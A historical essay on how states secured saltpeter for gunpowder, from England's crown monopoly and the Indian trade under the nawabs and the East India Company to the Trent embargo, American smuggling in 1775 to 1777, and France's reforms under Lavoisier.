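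Wars with Spain and France in the 1620s then raised the powder due each year to 576,000 pounds, while the crown fell behind on its payments. Between 1621 and 1625 it received powder worth £21,126 but paid only £12,100. The table gives figures for selected years from the accounts Morris used.

| Year | Powder due under contract (pounds) | Powder delivered to the crown (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1602 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
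| 1625 | 576,000 | 144,000 |
| 1627 | 576,000 | 336,000 |
| 1630 | 576,000 | 48,000 |
| 1631 | 576,000 | 0 |
| 1635 | 576,000 | 480,000 |
| 1637 | 576,000 | 576,000 |

Some of the powder the crown lacked had been made but sold to others. The Evelyns' contract let them sell to other customers when the crown failed to pay, and they had sold nearly 1.5 million pounds of powder this way by the time they lost the contract in 1636. Meanwhile, in 1628, the crown bought Dutch powder that one officer called worse than the Evelyns' and twice as expensive.

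Saltpeter was also in short supply. According to Cressy, Charles I aimed for 288 tons a year in the 1630s and struggled to get it. Morris estimates from a complaint by the Evelyns that saltpetermen delivered about 313,000 pounds a year between 1623 and 1637, or 72 percent of their quota. The Evelyns had been accused of breaking their contract, so they had a motive to blame the saltpetermen, but a royal commission accepted that the Evelyns had made as much powder as their saltpeter allowed.

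Imports filled part of the gap. Between May and November 1637, merchants brought in 28 percent of the saltpeter that reached the royal storehouse, according to figures in Malden. England thus relied on foreign saltpeter far less than it had in 1558, but still needed it. In November 1641, less than a year before the Civil War, saltpeter deliveries were more than 200,000 pounds short.

Historians have usually explained the policy by national security. Malden, for instance, writes that Elizabeth's ministers could not tolerate depending on the goodwill of a foreign prince. Morris argues that official statements about security were meant to win public support, and that the crown's conduct points at least as strongly to money. The crown banned imports of gunpowder only in 1637, after it had taken over all sales. By then it was paying £75 for every 2,400 pounds of powder and charging the public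 £180 for the same amount. Estimates from 1637 and 1638 put the crown's own use at no more than a fifth of the country's powder, so merchants and county militias paid most of the markup.

She finds that Honricke's grant was the only crown measure that clearly helped English industry, though she allows that the Evelyns' contract probably helped too, by guaranteeing them a market. Low fixed prices, unpaid bills and the suppression of other makers then held production back. Her evidence does not rule out a real concern for security. The government was short of money and wanted a safe supply of powder at other people's expense.

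### The quarrel over digging

Many of those other people had political influence, since landowners and clergymen kept dovecotes. An adviser writing in 1600, apparently for the queen's secretary Sir Robert Cecil, reported discontent in Parliament because saltpetermen had begun to dig up the grounds of "the better sort". He expected complaints even if the saltpetermen did the work "in the best manner that can be devised". When Parliament attacked royal monopolies the next year, Elizabeth canceled several but promised only to reform the one in saltpeter.

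The judges gave their opinion in 1606, and Sir Edward Coke, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, reported it. *Lord Coke, the Saltpeter Case* (2019), a post on a property-law blog, quotes the opinion at length. The judges held that the king could take saltpeter from private land because the defense of the realm required it and foreigners might cut off the supply. But his men had to leave the property in as good a state as they found it. They could not weaken the walls of any building or dig up the floor of a dwelling, because "my House is the safest Place for my Refuge". The judges also held that the king could not transfer the right to anyone else. In May 1607 James I nevertheless gave the Earl of Worcester, a privy councillor, the right to make saltpeter and gunpowder throughout England and Ireland for 21 years. The earl reportedly took 10 shillings from the saltpetermen on every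 hundredweight.

Parliament declared most monopolies illegal in the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, but it exempted gunpowder, along with printing, cannon and shot. A year later Lord Carew, the head of the Ordnance Office, which supplied the armed forces, opposed even a partial opening of the trade. He argued that if private mills could use foreign saltpeter, nobody could stop the saltpetermen from selling them English saltpeter too. The saltpetermen would then exhaust the ground, and the king would run short. Carew was probably right that English saltpeter would reach private mills, as the Bristol makers showed. His argument also meant that cheap powder for the crown depended on closing the market to everyone else.

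In 1627 Charles I tried to end the digging for saltpeter. He granted a patent to Sir John Brooke and Thomas Russell, who proposed to make it from urine without carts or damage to houses. The king ordered his subjects to save all human urine throughout the year, and as much of their animals' as they could. He threatened to regard anyone who neglected the order as "contemptuous and ill affected both to our person and estate" (quoted in Pitt, *The £300 Industrial Secret that Changed the World*). The scheme would have spared people with stables an occasional intrusion but given every household a daily chore. Morris found no sign that it ever worked.

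The digging continued, and in Oxfordshire a saltpeterman named Nicholas Stephens was so desperate to meet his quota that he let his men dig up churches. Cressy sees this as part of the background to the Petition of Right of 1628, in which Parliament asserted the liberties of subjects against the king. In 1637 Christopher Wren, a Wiltshire rector and the father of the architect, claimed damages for a stone dovecote with twenty-foot walls. The diggers had undermined it until the north wall fell in, and they refused to pay. Wren held an office in the Order of the Garter and could take his case directly to the king, but few of the saltpetermen's victims had such connections.

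Others could complain to the commissioners in London, who sent serious cases to the Star Chamber, a royal court. The historian Cressy says that the crown almost always sided with the saltpetermen, but Morris finds that it almost always sided with the complainants. Either way, the saltpeterman usually went back to the same district with the same powers and quota. The crown could have reduced these disputes by paying properly for carts and damage, but that would have made its gunpowder more expensive.

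Parliament ended the gunpowder monopoly in 1641 with an act that let anyone import saltpeter and powder or make powder in England. In the preamble, it blamed the monopoly for high prices and for the capture of English ships by pirates. Late that year, in the Grand Remonstrance, a list of grievances against Charles I, Parliament also condemned the "vexation and oppression" of the saltpetermen. Cressy counts anger at their digging as one cause of the opposition to Charles. It was a small one, since most of the Remonstrance's roughly two hundred clauses concerned religion, taxes and the king's advisers. The crown had provoked this anger, yet its supply of saltpeter remained inadequate.

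Once war came, Parliament did much the same as the king, and by October 1643 it had given its own agents the power to dig for saltpeter in pigeon houses, stables and outhouses between sunrise and sunset. Charles had lost the main powder mills around London and turned to the gunpowder makers he had spent years trying to suppress. William Baber of Bristol became his leading powdermaker and delivered nearly 150 barrels in the first half of 1643. The republican government that followed the war kept the old digging system until 1656, when Parliament required saltpetermen to get an owner's permission first. Growing imports from India later made the digging unnecessary.

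## Can a state hold the main foreign source? Indian saltpeter, 1618 to 1861

The Indian saltpeter that ended digging in English stables came mostly from Bihar, a province on the Ganges some 300 miles inland from Calcutta. The Dutch East India Company shipped the first Indian saltpeter to Europe in 1618, from India's southeast coast, and the English East India Company began buying three years later. English saltpeter had lain under private buildings all over the country, but most of Bihar's passed through one city, Patna, and down one river system, so a ruler who controlled both could decide who bought it. Indian governors had this power until 1757, when the English Company began to take it from them.

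### Why Bihar's saltpeter was cheap

In Bihar the climate replaced much of the labor that went into a European saltpeter heap. Monsoon floods soaked soil rich in dung and rotting plants, and as the water evaporated in the dry months it left a crust of nitrate and other salts. People and cattle had lived there in large numbers since the time of the Buddha. Firewood and labor were cheap, and boats could carry heavy goods to the sea. James Frey argues in *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* (*The Historian*, 2009) that no other region had all of these advantages. Bihar also had customers and experience. By the 1460s the sultans of Bengal and neighboring Jaunpur ran saltpeter production as a state monopoly through their chief merchants.

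Saltpeter cost very little to ship to Europe. Ships returning with silk and cotton needed weight low in the hold, and saltpeter was ballast that a captain could sell on arrival. Islam's *Saltpetre*, an entry in the encyclopedia Banglapedia, puts the freight charge at zero.

The nuniyas, poor families whose work higher castes considered polluting, made the saltpeter. From July to September they kept other people's cattle on rented plots for a few hours a day and plowed the urine into the soil. After the rains they scraped up the residue and boiled it down in clay pots over a wood-fired furnace. The men dug, while the women and children gathered fuel and tended the fire. A nineteenth-century British observer thought one family could make between 634 and 1,155 kilograms of raw saltpeter in a season, and refining removed 40 to 60 percent of that. At those rates, the 4,500 tons that Europeans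 shipped from India each year in the 1770s would have taken roughly 6,500 to 18,000 families to make.

### Licenses and loans under the nawabs

Production in Bihar was therefore about as scattered as it was in England, but the nawab, the Mughal governor, had an easier way to control it, because the nuniyas could not get through a season without credit. Merchants in Patna advanced money to agents, who lent it to the nuniyas and took repayment in saltpeter under yearly contracts. The agents posted bonds of up to 1,000 rupees, about five times a Dutch artisan's annual wage, to guarantee that they would not take bribes from a rival buyer.

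Each year the nawab granted what contemporaries called the saltpeter farm, the right to run the trade, usually to his chief merchant. The holder licensed only a few nuniyas to make saltpeter, and the rest could make only cooking salt, which used a nearly identical process. He also licensed the few merchants who could buy saltpeter. In theory the region's whole output came to Patna, where he sold it to approved customers. European companies tried to play the Patna merchants off against one another and usually failed, because the chief merchant could revoke the license of anyone who broke ranks.

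Mughal rulers used this power mainly to supply their own armies and to raise money. The emperor claimed the right to buy first each season. In 1629 Shah Jahan ordered 234 tons for a campaign in Afghanistan. The order took most of the saltpeter on sale at Agra and left the Dutch and English to compete for the rest. Early in the eighteenth century a rumor spread that the Ottoman sultan had asked the Mughals to stop selling saltpeter to Christian powers. No ban followed, but prices at Patna roughly doubled and did not come down again.

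Buyers in London knew how much they depended on saltpeter. Jha (2013), in *The political economy of the Ganga River*, quotes an English pamphlet of 1693 which warned that without saltpeter the country could "neither Fight nor Trade, or send a Ship to Sea". The pamphlet advised England to buy it from its enemies if there was no other way to get it.

### Dutch dominance and the pact of 1736

For more than a century the Dutch were the largest European buyers of Indian saltpeter. In 1632 their engineers helped the Mughals besiege the Portuguese at Hughli, and in return the Dutch company received low duties and a license to buy saltpeter in Bengal. By 1645 it had agents in the producing districts of Bihar, seven years before the English had any regular presence in Bengal. In 1688 Dutch merchants at Patna estimated that Bihar had about 6,100 tons of unrefined saltpeter for sale each year. The Dutch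 bought 1,046 tons and the English 815, so more than two-thirds went to Asian buyers or stayed unsold.

The Dutch company also planned better, giving its agents in Bengal a fixed quota to send home each year, while English purchases swung widely. Profits of nearly 1,000 percent in the early 1650s drew too many sellers into the European market, and both companies learned to hold back stock there to keep prices up. The English weakened their position by closing their post at Patna for about three years from 1715. By the time they returned, a former agent had taken over their share of the trade, and they recovered it only because the nawab withdrew the agent's grant.

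*The Economy of Bengal from 1704 to 1740* (Bhattacharya, 1954) uses the English Company's records to describe how the European companies later competed for saltpeter. In 1732 the English ordered 70,000 maunds (a local unit of weight) to try to push the Dutch out. Ordinary saltpeter cost three or four rupees a maund, but the price could reach seven when the companies bid against each other. Indian officials bought saltpeter too. Haji Ahmed, whose brother later became nawab of Bengal, bought it at Patna with his son and tried to sell it to the Europeans downriver at a higher price.

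The companies responded by forming a buyers' cartel. In July 1736 the French, Dutch and English in Bengal signed a two-year agreement. According to Frey, the three would divide in fixed proportions all the saltpeter that the agents bought, put those agents under joint control, and shut out Danish, Swedish and Austrian merchants. They also agreed not to buy from officials and nobles.

The pact had no terms on who would control the boats, and the Dutch hired nearly all of them. Partners without boats could not use their shares of the saltpeter, and Dutch exports rose from about 980 tons a year to 1,630. The companies let the agreement lapse in 1738. That same summer they failed to agree on a joint defense of Patna against the Marathas, a rival Indian power. The English wanted the others to match their number of European soldiers or pay an equal share of the cost, and the others replied that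 the English had the most to lose.

Transport was a weak point for everyone. A barge held 150 to 200 tons, so the loss of one could noticeably reduce a year's exports. Landlords, river pirates and the nawab's officials attacked the barges, and the companies sent soldiers upriver to guard them. But many of the soldiers on the English "Patna fleet" smuggled salt for their own profit, and they mutinied when the Company's council in Calcutta forbade it in 1734.

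After 1740 a stronger nawab, Alivardi Khan, returned the trade to Indian control. He sold the saltpeter monopoly for limited terms to Indian merchants and to Khwajah Wajid, an Armenian from Iran, who dictated terms to the Europeans. By 1750 the English Company was a large customer with no control over its supplier, and it owed the family of one of these monopolists 1.6 million rupees.

### The monopoly after Plassey

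In 1757 the British took the main French post in Bengal, and the Company's army under Robert Clive defeated the nawab at Plassey. The nawab's successor, Mir Jafar, owed his position to the Company and soon gave it a permanent monopoly on all saltpeter in his territory, which included Bihar. Khwajah Wajid, fearing for his business, conspired with the Dutch to bring in troops, but the Company's army ambushed them in 1759. From 1758 to 1763, for most of the Seven Years' War, British ships carried almost all the saltpeter that left India for Europe.

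The Company's hold on the saltpeter supply was still not secure. War broke out again in Bengal in 1763, Indian forces overran the Company's post at Patna, and the trade stopped until the British won the battle of Buxar the next year. Even then, the Company's finances were so disordered that it suspended nearly all its business in Bihar for a time.

The Company kept most of the nawabs' system and put itself in charge. Its resident at Patna now collected the tax on each furnace, which had previously gone to the holder of the saltpeter farm. The same merchants and agents advanced money to the same nuniyas, on terms set in Calcutta and London. The Company treated nuniyas as smugglers if they worked without its license or sold to private buyers. By the 1790s most nuniyas in territory under direct or indirect British control had gone out of business, joined the Company or begun working in secret.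 Nobody knows how much saltpeter the secret producers made.

The Company came close to denying saltpeter to other Indian states altogether. In the 1760s it let the Raja of Banaras, an ally, make 176 tons a year for local use. Later it pressed Indian rulers to close their saltpeter works and accept a yearly allowance. The effects were visible in 1799, when British troops took the fort of Sadashivagarh from Tipu Sultan of Mysore, one of the Company's most determined opponents, and found 100,000 musket balls, enough powder to fire a quarter of them and no saltpeter. Frey says the fort was rather well supplied by Indian standards. He argues that the monopoly played a major part in disarming South Asia before the British took full control, but one fort's inventory is weak evidence for so large a claim, and Mysore was also losing a war on several fronts.

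The Company's own people sometimes undermined it. The British Resident in Awadh, a kingdom west of Bihar, set up a private saltpeter monopoly there and made a fortune selling to the Company.

### Selling to rivals

The Company treated European powers more gently. After the peace of 1763 it let France and the Netherlands buy saltpeter again. The Dutch could buy 1,600 tons a year at cost and bid for more at auction. The 1,600 tons was almost exactly what they had shipped each year at the height of their dominance, but their profit had fallen to 15 to 20 percent, from about 200 percent earlier in the century.

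The arrangement held only in peacetime. When France and the Netherlands entered the American war, the Company stopped their purchases and British forces occupied French trading posts across India, including the one at Patna. According to Wanner's (2016) study of Anglo-French relations in India, *Britsko-francouzské vztahy v Indii 1787–1794 v zrcadle pramenů úřadu generálních guvernérů*, France got the posts back in 1783 but without the right to fortify them. That left them easy to seize, and Britain took them again after war broke out in 1793. It seized the Dutch posts after France overran the Netherlands in 1795. Danish merchants, who normally bought about 350 tons a year at Patna and sold most of it to German states, lost their access when Britain went to war with Denmark in 1801.

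A wartime cut-off sometimes only delayed supply. In 1786 and 1787 the Dutch shipped an unusually large 2,500 tons of saltpeter from Bengal, because they were clearing stocks they had collected but could not send home during the previous war.

Frey quotes no minister or director who said the policy was meant to make rivals dependent, so dependence may have been more a result of the policy than its aim. There were also good commercial reasons to sell to likely enemies.

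Britain had more saltpeter than it could use. Frey calculates that the Company shipped enough each year to make about 3,600 tons of gunpowder, while the whole empire used 906 tons in a peaceful year. The 906-ton figure is probably too low. *The British Gunpowder Industry and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (Radburn 2023) finds from customs ledgers that Africa received 58 million pounds of British powder between 1698 and 1807, or 12 percent of output, so total output must have averaged about 2,000 tons a year across war and peace. That still leaves a large surplus, which Britain stockpiled or sold abroad, often through Hamburg.

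Dutch buyers also brought gold and silver to Bengal, and the Dutch settlements gave English officials a discreet way to send their private fortunes home. A permanent ban would have given every government in Europe a reason to pay for its own saltpeter works. According to a German scholar of the time, almost all the German states had abandoned theirs by the 1790s for cheaper and better Indian saltpeter from England and Holland. France, which had already lost its supply once, rebuilt its domestic industry instead.

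The British therefore kept the price low enough in peacetime that most rivals did not prepare for war. This worked best against states that looked only at the price, and much less well against a government willing to pay three times as much for a secure supply or to fill its warehouses before fighting began.

### What the monopoly cost

Low saltpeter prices hurt the Company. Between 1763 and 1793 the price in Europe fell by half, and from 1780 the Company limited production to stop it falling further. In the 1770s the Company lost money on saltpeter in some years and made between £14,000 and £26,000 in the others. Those accounts leave out its earnings from sales to the Dutch, French and Danes in India, so the monopoly as a whole may have done somewhat better.

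The British government made matters worse by insisting on cheap saltpeter for itself. A 1683 law obliged the Company to supply the crown with 1,050 tons at £38 a ton, and a 1791 act again fixed the terms on which it had to sell. Between 1793 and 1809 the Company delivered about 25,000 tons to the Ordnance Office, which supplied the armed forces, and a similar amount to private mills. It lost £436,000, a figure for which Frey relies on William Milburn's *Oriental Commerce* of 1813.

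The loss averaged about £27,000 a year over those years, a small sum for keeping Britain armed against Napoleon. Frey also writes that the act set the price at less than a third of the cost of shipping the saltpeter, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of that size. If the whole loss fell on the Ordnance's share, it came to about £17 a ton. The price would then have been below £9 a ton, but the government had been paying several times that in the 1780s. The loss is plausible, but such a low price may not be the right explanation for it.

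Elizabeth and her successors had pushed the cost of saltpeter onto stable owners, carters and saltpetermen. Parliament pushed it onto the Company, which could pass it on to the nuniyas. They stayed poor and in debt, and in 1814 a group of them petitioned British officials about their conditions.

When the directors gave up the monopoly in 1811, with great relief, private English merchants rushed to send record quantities to London. The result in Bihar was chaos, because producers and financiers were used to contracts with one large buyer and resisted an open market. In 1813 the Company had to take the business back. Owning the land was not enough to guarantee a supply, because the nuniyas could not produce saltpeter without advances, which someone had to finance every year.

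Much of Britain's Indian saltpeter went into gunpowder for trade rather than for its armed forces. British mills bought the saltpeter at the Company's twice-yearly London auctions, and merchants shipped much of the finished powder to West Africa, where they exchanged it for enslaved people. Radburn finds that this trade took a third of British powder output at its peak, between 1786 and 1792. *The Nitrate That Shaped the World*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada, argues that powder made from Indian saltpeter influenced the scale of the slave trade and helped Liverpool and Bristol become centers of it.

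### Did Britain control 70 percent of the world's supply?

The argument that control can last depends heavily on Frey's estimate, which Cressy also gives, that India made 70 percent of the world's saltpeter. Frey starts with the 4,500 tons that Europeans exported from India each year in the 1770s and adds half as much again for use within India, which makes 6,750 tons. He then estimates that the rest of the world made 2,800 tons: 1,500 in Europe, 1,000 in East and Southeast Asia, and 300 in the Middle East.

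The export figure holds up, since the Abbé Raynal, a French writer of the period whom Bhattacharya cites, put European exports at about ten million pounds a year, or some 4,500 tons. The other parts are weaker. Frey's own figures for France, Russia and Sweden add up to 1,974 tons, well over the 1,500 he allows for all of Europe, although his Russian figure is deliberately generous. The amount that Indians used themselves is a guess, and Jha thinks Indian demand may have been only modest. There is hardly any evidence for China, where half the provinces had saltpeter grounds.

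The share changes with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| What the calculation counts | India (tons) | Others (tons) | India's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey's estimate for the 1770s | 6,750 | 2,800 | 71% |
| The same, with the higher European total | 6,750 | 3,274 | 67% |
| Others' output at the end of the 1780s, Indian output unchanged | 6,750 | 4,500 | 60% |
| Indian exports only, 1770s | 4,500 | 2,800 | 62% |
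| Exports through Calcutta only, 1770s | 4,050 | 3,250 | 55% |

Frey says India's share stayed at 70 percent in the 1780s because its exports more than doubled. But he also says the Company restricted production in those years to keep the price up. Both claims are unlikely to be true of the same decade, so 60 percent is a fairer figure for the end of the 1780s.

Britain also did not control all of India's output. In the 1770s the Company did not rule Mysore, Awadh or the Maratha lands, all of which could make saltpeter. But it held the port through which 90 percent of exports left, so the last row of the table comes closest to what Britain could withhold from Europe. This was a little over half of the supply rather than 70 percent. It was still far more than any rival had, and it was by far the cheapest.

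Several of Frey's other numbers are badly wrong, seemingly because of mistakes with units. He says Prussia used 37,146 tons of gunpowder in the Seven Years' War, or about 5,300 tons a year, but Prussia's own mills made 254 tons a year. According to Cressy, Britain, which had the largest navy in the world, used 647 tons a year in the same war. Making 5,300 tons of gunpowder a year would have taken nearly 4,000 tons of saltpeter, almost as much as India exported annually.

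He also writes that the Dutch brought 40 tons of gold a year into Bengal in the late 1770s, which he values in a note at £350,000 to £450,000. A "ton of gold" was a Dutch term for 100,000 guilders, and 40 of them come to roughly that sum. Forty metric tons of gold would have been worth more than ten times as much.

He puts exports from Calcutta after 1815 at 15,252 tons a year, which he calls a third of the wartime level. That implies wartime exports of about 45,000 tons a year, but his own count of deliveries in Britain between 1793 and 1809 comes to about 3,000 tons a year. The larger numbers may be totals for several years.

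How much saltpeter the Company bought is also uncertain. Frey estimates 2,238 tons a year in the 1750s, counting a maund as about 44 kilograms. Bhattacharya reports that a fleet from Patna was carrying 24,080 maunds in 10,200 bags in August 1738. If a bag weighed 150 to 170 pounds, as Frey says, a maund was only 29 to 33 kilograms, and Frey's estimate is too high by a third or more. This check is rough because bags varied in size.

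These errors mean that his tonnages need support from another source before they can be relied on heavily, though none of the errors directly affects the 70 percent figure.

### The Trent embargo of 1861

The monopoly ended when Parliament stopped the Company's trading in the 1830s, and Indian contractors took over the saltpeter business. But Britain still ruled Bihar, and much of the saltpeter still passed through London, where the government could stop it by proclamation.

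The United States had become a large buyer of Indian saltpeter, for mining and clearing land as well as for weapons. When the Civil War began in 1861, the Union depended on it for gunpowder, and that autumn du Pont, the leading American powder maker, bought large amounts in Britain for the Union. On November 8 a Union warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys, as the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair* recounts. The news reached England on November 25 and caused an outcry.

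Two days later a man named J. MacKenzie wrote to the foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, about du Pont's purchases. He called them "more than a year's supply for that Government even in time of War" and suspected that Washington was stocking up before a break with Britain. *Lincoln's Diplomatic Dilemma* (Thuersam, 2018), a blog post that reproduces an older account, quotes the letter. On November 30 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, asked his cabinet to consider Russell's proposal to ban exports of arms, gunpowder and saltpeter. The government then halted shipments to the United States, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Trent Affair*, and du Pont's saltpeter stayed in Britain. The royal proclamations also covered other nitrates and lead (Osborne, *Britain rescinds its Trent Affair restrictions on the export of saltpeter*).

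Britain demanded the envoys' release and an apology. Washington freed the two men around the new year, and Britain lifted the restrictions on February 5, 1862. It is hard to say how much the embargo contributed to their release, because the Union also faced the prospect of war with the Royal Navy while it was already fighting the Confederacy. But the timing made the embargo unusually powerful. If du Pont's cargo had sailed a few weeks earlier, the Union would have had a year to look for other saltpeter, and an embargo would have had little effect.

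Britain resumed sales once it had got what it wanted. The value of India's saltpeter exports had tripled to £600,000 at the start of the war, and reached £900,000 before the war ended.

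## Could smuggling and home production make up for a cut-off? America and France, 1774 to 1815

Britain lifted the *Trent* embargo before the Union ran short of powder, but two of Britain's earlier enemies had to fight through much longer cut-offs. The American rebels of 1775 had hardly any powder mills and relied mostly on smuggling. France had a large saltpeter industry but few foreign sellers once it was at war with most of Europe, so it dug saltpeter at home.

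### The American shortage

In October 1774, six months before the first fighting, the British government banned unlicensed exports of gunpowder and arms. The ban was aimed at the American colonies, which had almost stopped making powder. According to *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick 2013), colonists had milled powder since at least 1639 but let their mills decay after the 1750s because British powder was cheaper. Dick counts one working mill in 1775, at Frankford in Pennsylvania, though other writers count three.

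That August, George Washington, who was besieging the British in Boston, ordered a count of his army's gunpowder and learned that it had half a pound per man. One of his generals recalled that Washington did not speak for half an hour. Neighboring colonies soon sent enough powder to ease the crisis.

The rebels also took powder from the British. *Enough Gunpowder to Start a Revolution* recounts that they captured the cargo of the *Phillipa*, a merchant ship carrying 13,000 pounds of powder to Savannah. On the night of August 14, raiders working for Congress broke through the roof of the powder magazine on Bermuda and, with help from islanders, carried off about 100 barrels. Washington had also sent a ship for this powder, but it arrived weeks too late.

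### Saltpeter from American households

Congress and the colonial governments hoped households would make saltpeter. In December 1775 Maryland offered a bonus of several pence a pound, and a Baltimore newspaper printed a method devised by Charles Wiesenthal, the colony's inspector of gunpowder (*All the Dung and Other Putrescible Matter* reproduces it). Virginia advertised instructions for making gunpowder and offered to pay citizens for what they produced, according to an essay by Goodrich.

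The campaign produced little. The earth took half a year or more to ripen, and many of the printed instructions were bad. *How not to make saltpetre* (2013), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, reports that the historian David Hsiung found, for example, that some recipes did not mention heating the water, so they extracted saltpeter poorly. Experienced makers kept their methods to themselves. Confident amateurs, including the physician Benjamin Rush, drowned out other advice whether or not they were right.

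American mills made only 100,000 pounds of powder from 1775 through 1777, or about 15 tons a year, according to Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution*. Figures in James Frey's article *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* suggest that the colonies had normally used some 120 tons a year in peacetime. Congress built a powder works near Valley Forge in 1776, but it burned down in March 1777, probably because of arson. The remaining mills began to run out of saltpeter that year.

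### Powder from abroad

On September 19, 1775, Congress set up a Secret Committee to import up to 500 tons of gunpowder, or saltpeter and sulfur in place of some of it. The colonies had to pay with their own produce, so Congress relaxed its 1774 boycott of British trade. Much of the powder came through the Caribbean. Dutch merchants on St Eustatius sold to American ships until Britain captured the island in 1781. French merchants were shipping powder through the West Indies before their government agreed to help.

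The French government then began secretly supplying the rebels. Silas Deane, the American agent in France, arranged for almost a million pounds of powder. The playwright Pierre Beaumarchais ran a front company that handled much of the aid. Orlando Stephenson's article *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776* (1925) treats these supplies as decisive for the American victory at Saratoga in 1777, according to a summary by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies.

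Writers often say that nine-tenths of American powder came from abroad. Revolutionary War Journal gives this share for the whole war without showing the calculation, and credits it all to French colonies in the West Indies, which leaves out the Dutch. The journal's other figures fit the claim, since 100,000 pounds milled by Americans and just over a million sent by France would make the foreign share about 91 percent. But the French shipments began only in mid-1776 and the journal gives no end date for them, so the two totals may cover different years. Including captured powder and the colonies' existing stores would lower the foreign share, while counting imported saltpeter would raise it, since several American mills depended on it to keep running. Nine-tenths is a reasonable estimate for mid-1776 to the end of 1777, but the share was probably lower in the first year of the war.

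Dick credits Lavoisier's reforms with quickly restoring French production. The reforms can have contributed little to the powder that reached America in 1776, because French saltpeter output was only 6 percent higher that year than in 1775. A million pounds of powder contains about 340 tons of saltpeter, almost two-fifths of what France made in 1776. Much of that saltpeter therefore probably came from older stocks. France could also still buy Indian saltpeter from the East India Company, as it could in any year of peace, so some of the powder that American soldiers fired at British troops may have contained saltpeter sold by a British company.

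Britain could control its own exports, but it could not stop French and Dutch merchants from supplying the rebels without risking war with both countries. The rebels had survived their most vulnerable years by the time France entered the war openly in 1778 and Britain declared war on the Dutch in 1780.

The American rebels never had plenty of powder. Dick's evidence points to repeated shortages, although Cressy concludes that France supplied all they needed. In November 1776 the British captured more than 400,000 rounds of ammunition at Fort Lee, in New Jersey. Throughout the war Washington issued orders against wasting powder, and in 1780 his chief of artillery calculated that a siege of New York would take more than the army could expect to have. Smuggling was sufficient partly because the rebels used so little. The million pounds of powder from France was about 450 tons, while Britain,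 which was supplying a navy and fighting around the world, used over 1,600 tons a year.

### France rebuilds its industry, 1775 to 1788

France lost its supply of Indian saltpeter in the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763. A private company, the Powder Farm, had run the royal monopoly on powder and saltpeter since 1665. It made huge profits on hunting and export powder but left the army and navy short, according to *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres* (Bret 1994). During the war France made about 725 tons of powder a year, half of what the government thought it needed, and Bret counts the shortage among the causes of the French defeat. The Farm's diggers scraped the walls and floors of stables, cellars and sometimes houses, and people resented them much as the English had resented saltpetermen.

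On July 1, 1775, the finance minister, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, replaced the company with a state agency, the Régie des Poudres. One of its four directors was the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. The agency sent its regional officials 33 questions about how they made saltpeter, and 20 of the replies survive, totaling about 350 pages. It also prompted the Academy of Sciences to offer a prize for better methods. The Academy found no entry good enough in 1778 and gave the prize in 1782 to the Thouvenel brothers, a powder official and a doctor. Academy members, including Lavoisier, could not compete, though Frey writes that he won.

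Forced digging ended gradually, if at all, although Frey also writes that the reform abolished it. A royal decree of 1777 exempted communities that set up artificial nitre beds (heaps for growing saltpeter), so diggers still had rights elsewhere. As late as 1793 the law allowed saltpetermen to dig the largest and best-known deposits.

The reformers placed their greatest hopes in the nitre beds. The agency published a manual with Swedish designs in 1777, and nobles, chemists and even small villages built beds. Bret considers the long-run results disappointing. Mauskopf (1995), in *Lavoisier and the improvement of gunpowder production*, calls the effort unsuccessful and thinks the agency's scientific training for its officials did more for gunpowder. Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, who later founded the American powder company, was one of the trainees.

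Potash did far more than nitre beds to raise output. The wood ashes that French makers traditionally used left much of the calcium nitrate in their earth unconverted. The agency taught makers to use refined potash and paid bonuses to those who exceeded their contracts. In Touraine, Anjou and Poitou, where an official named Riffault promoted the method, output doubled in four years.

France's total saltpeter production rose from 832 tons in 1775 to 1,273 in 1784 and 1,812 in 1788. The first two figures come from Cressy and the last from Frey, and they agree with Bret's statement that output doubled in twelve years. Lavoisier's admirers later exaggerated the increase, crediting him with quintupling output. Frey's claim that home production saved France £21 million by 1788 is also far too high. At the £38 a ton that the East India Company had once charged the British crown, all the saltpeter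 France made between 1775 and 1788 would have been worth less than £1 million. Frey may have mistaken livres for pounds sterling.

Frey estimates that France needed at least 1,500 tons of powder a year, which takes about 1,125 tons of saltpeter. French output passed that level between 1776 and 1784. Reaching it therefore took at most nine years from the start of the reform, but up to 26 from the British cut-off in 1758, because the government waited so long to act. By 1788 France had 2,265 tons of powder in store, enough for about two years, but it was still importing several shiploads of Indian saltpeter a year, mainly for its best artillery powder.

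The agency tried to replace saltpeter altogether with potassium chlorate, a more violent explosive whose properties the chemist Claude Berthollet had just discovered. In October 1788 a trial batch blew up at the Essonnes powder mill and killed two people. Lavoisier, his wife and Berthollet narrowly escaped.

### The saltpeter levy of 1793 and 1794

France went to war with Austria and Prussia in 1792 and with Britain in 1793. That August the revolutionary parliament, the Convention, eased the rules on collecting saltpeter and raised the price it paid (Grapí Vilumara, 1995, *Una reapreciació dels orígens del sistema de les afinitats de Berthollet*). The armies were growing so fast that these measures did not supply enough saltpeter.

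On December 4 Claude-Antoine Prieur, who managed war supplies for the Committee of Public Safety, the group then governing France, proposed that all citizens help produce saltpeter. The text is in *Rapport, présenté par Prieur (de la Côte-d'Or)* (1912). The decree that followed "invited" citizens to wash the earth of their own cellars and stables and sell the saltpeter to the state. Towns were to open shared workshops, and officials would read two pages of instructions aloud at the local liberty tree on three successive public holidays. In his speech Prieur warned that anyone who knowingly hid useful material would count as a counter-revolutionary. This was during the Terror, so few people can have felt free to refuse. Still, the decree gave owners a better bargain than the English crown had, because they could sell the saltpeter under their floors, from which English stable owners had gained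 nothing.

The Committee called two gunners from each district to Paris for courses in making saltpeter, powder and cannon. On February 1, 1794, the National Convention set up a commission to run arms and powder production. Berthollet and the mathematician Gaspard Monge directed a new refinery at Saint-Germain-des-Prés and a powder works at Grenelle, just outside Paris. The refinery purified saltpeter in days instead of two months, and the works could make powder in one day.

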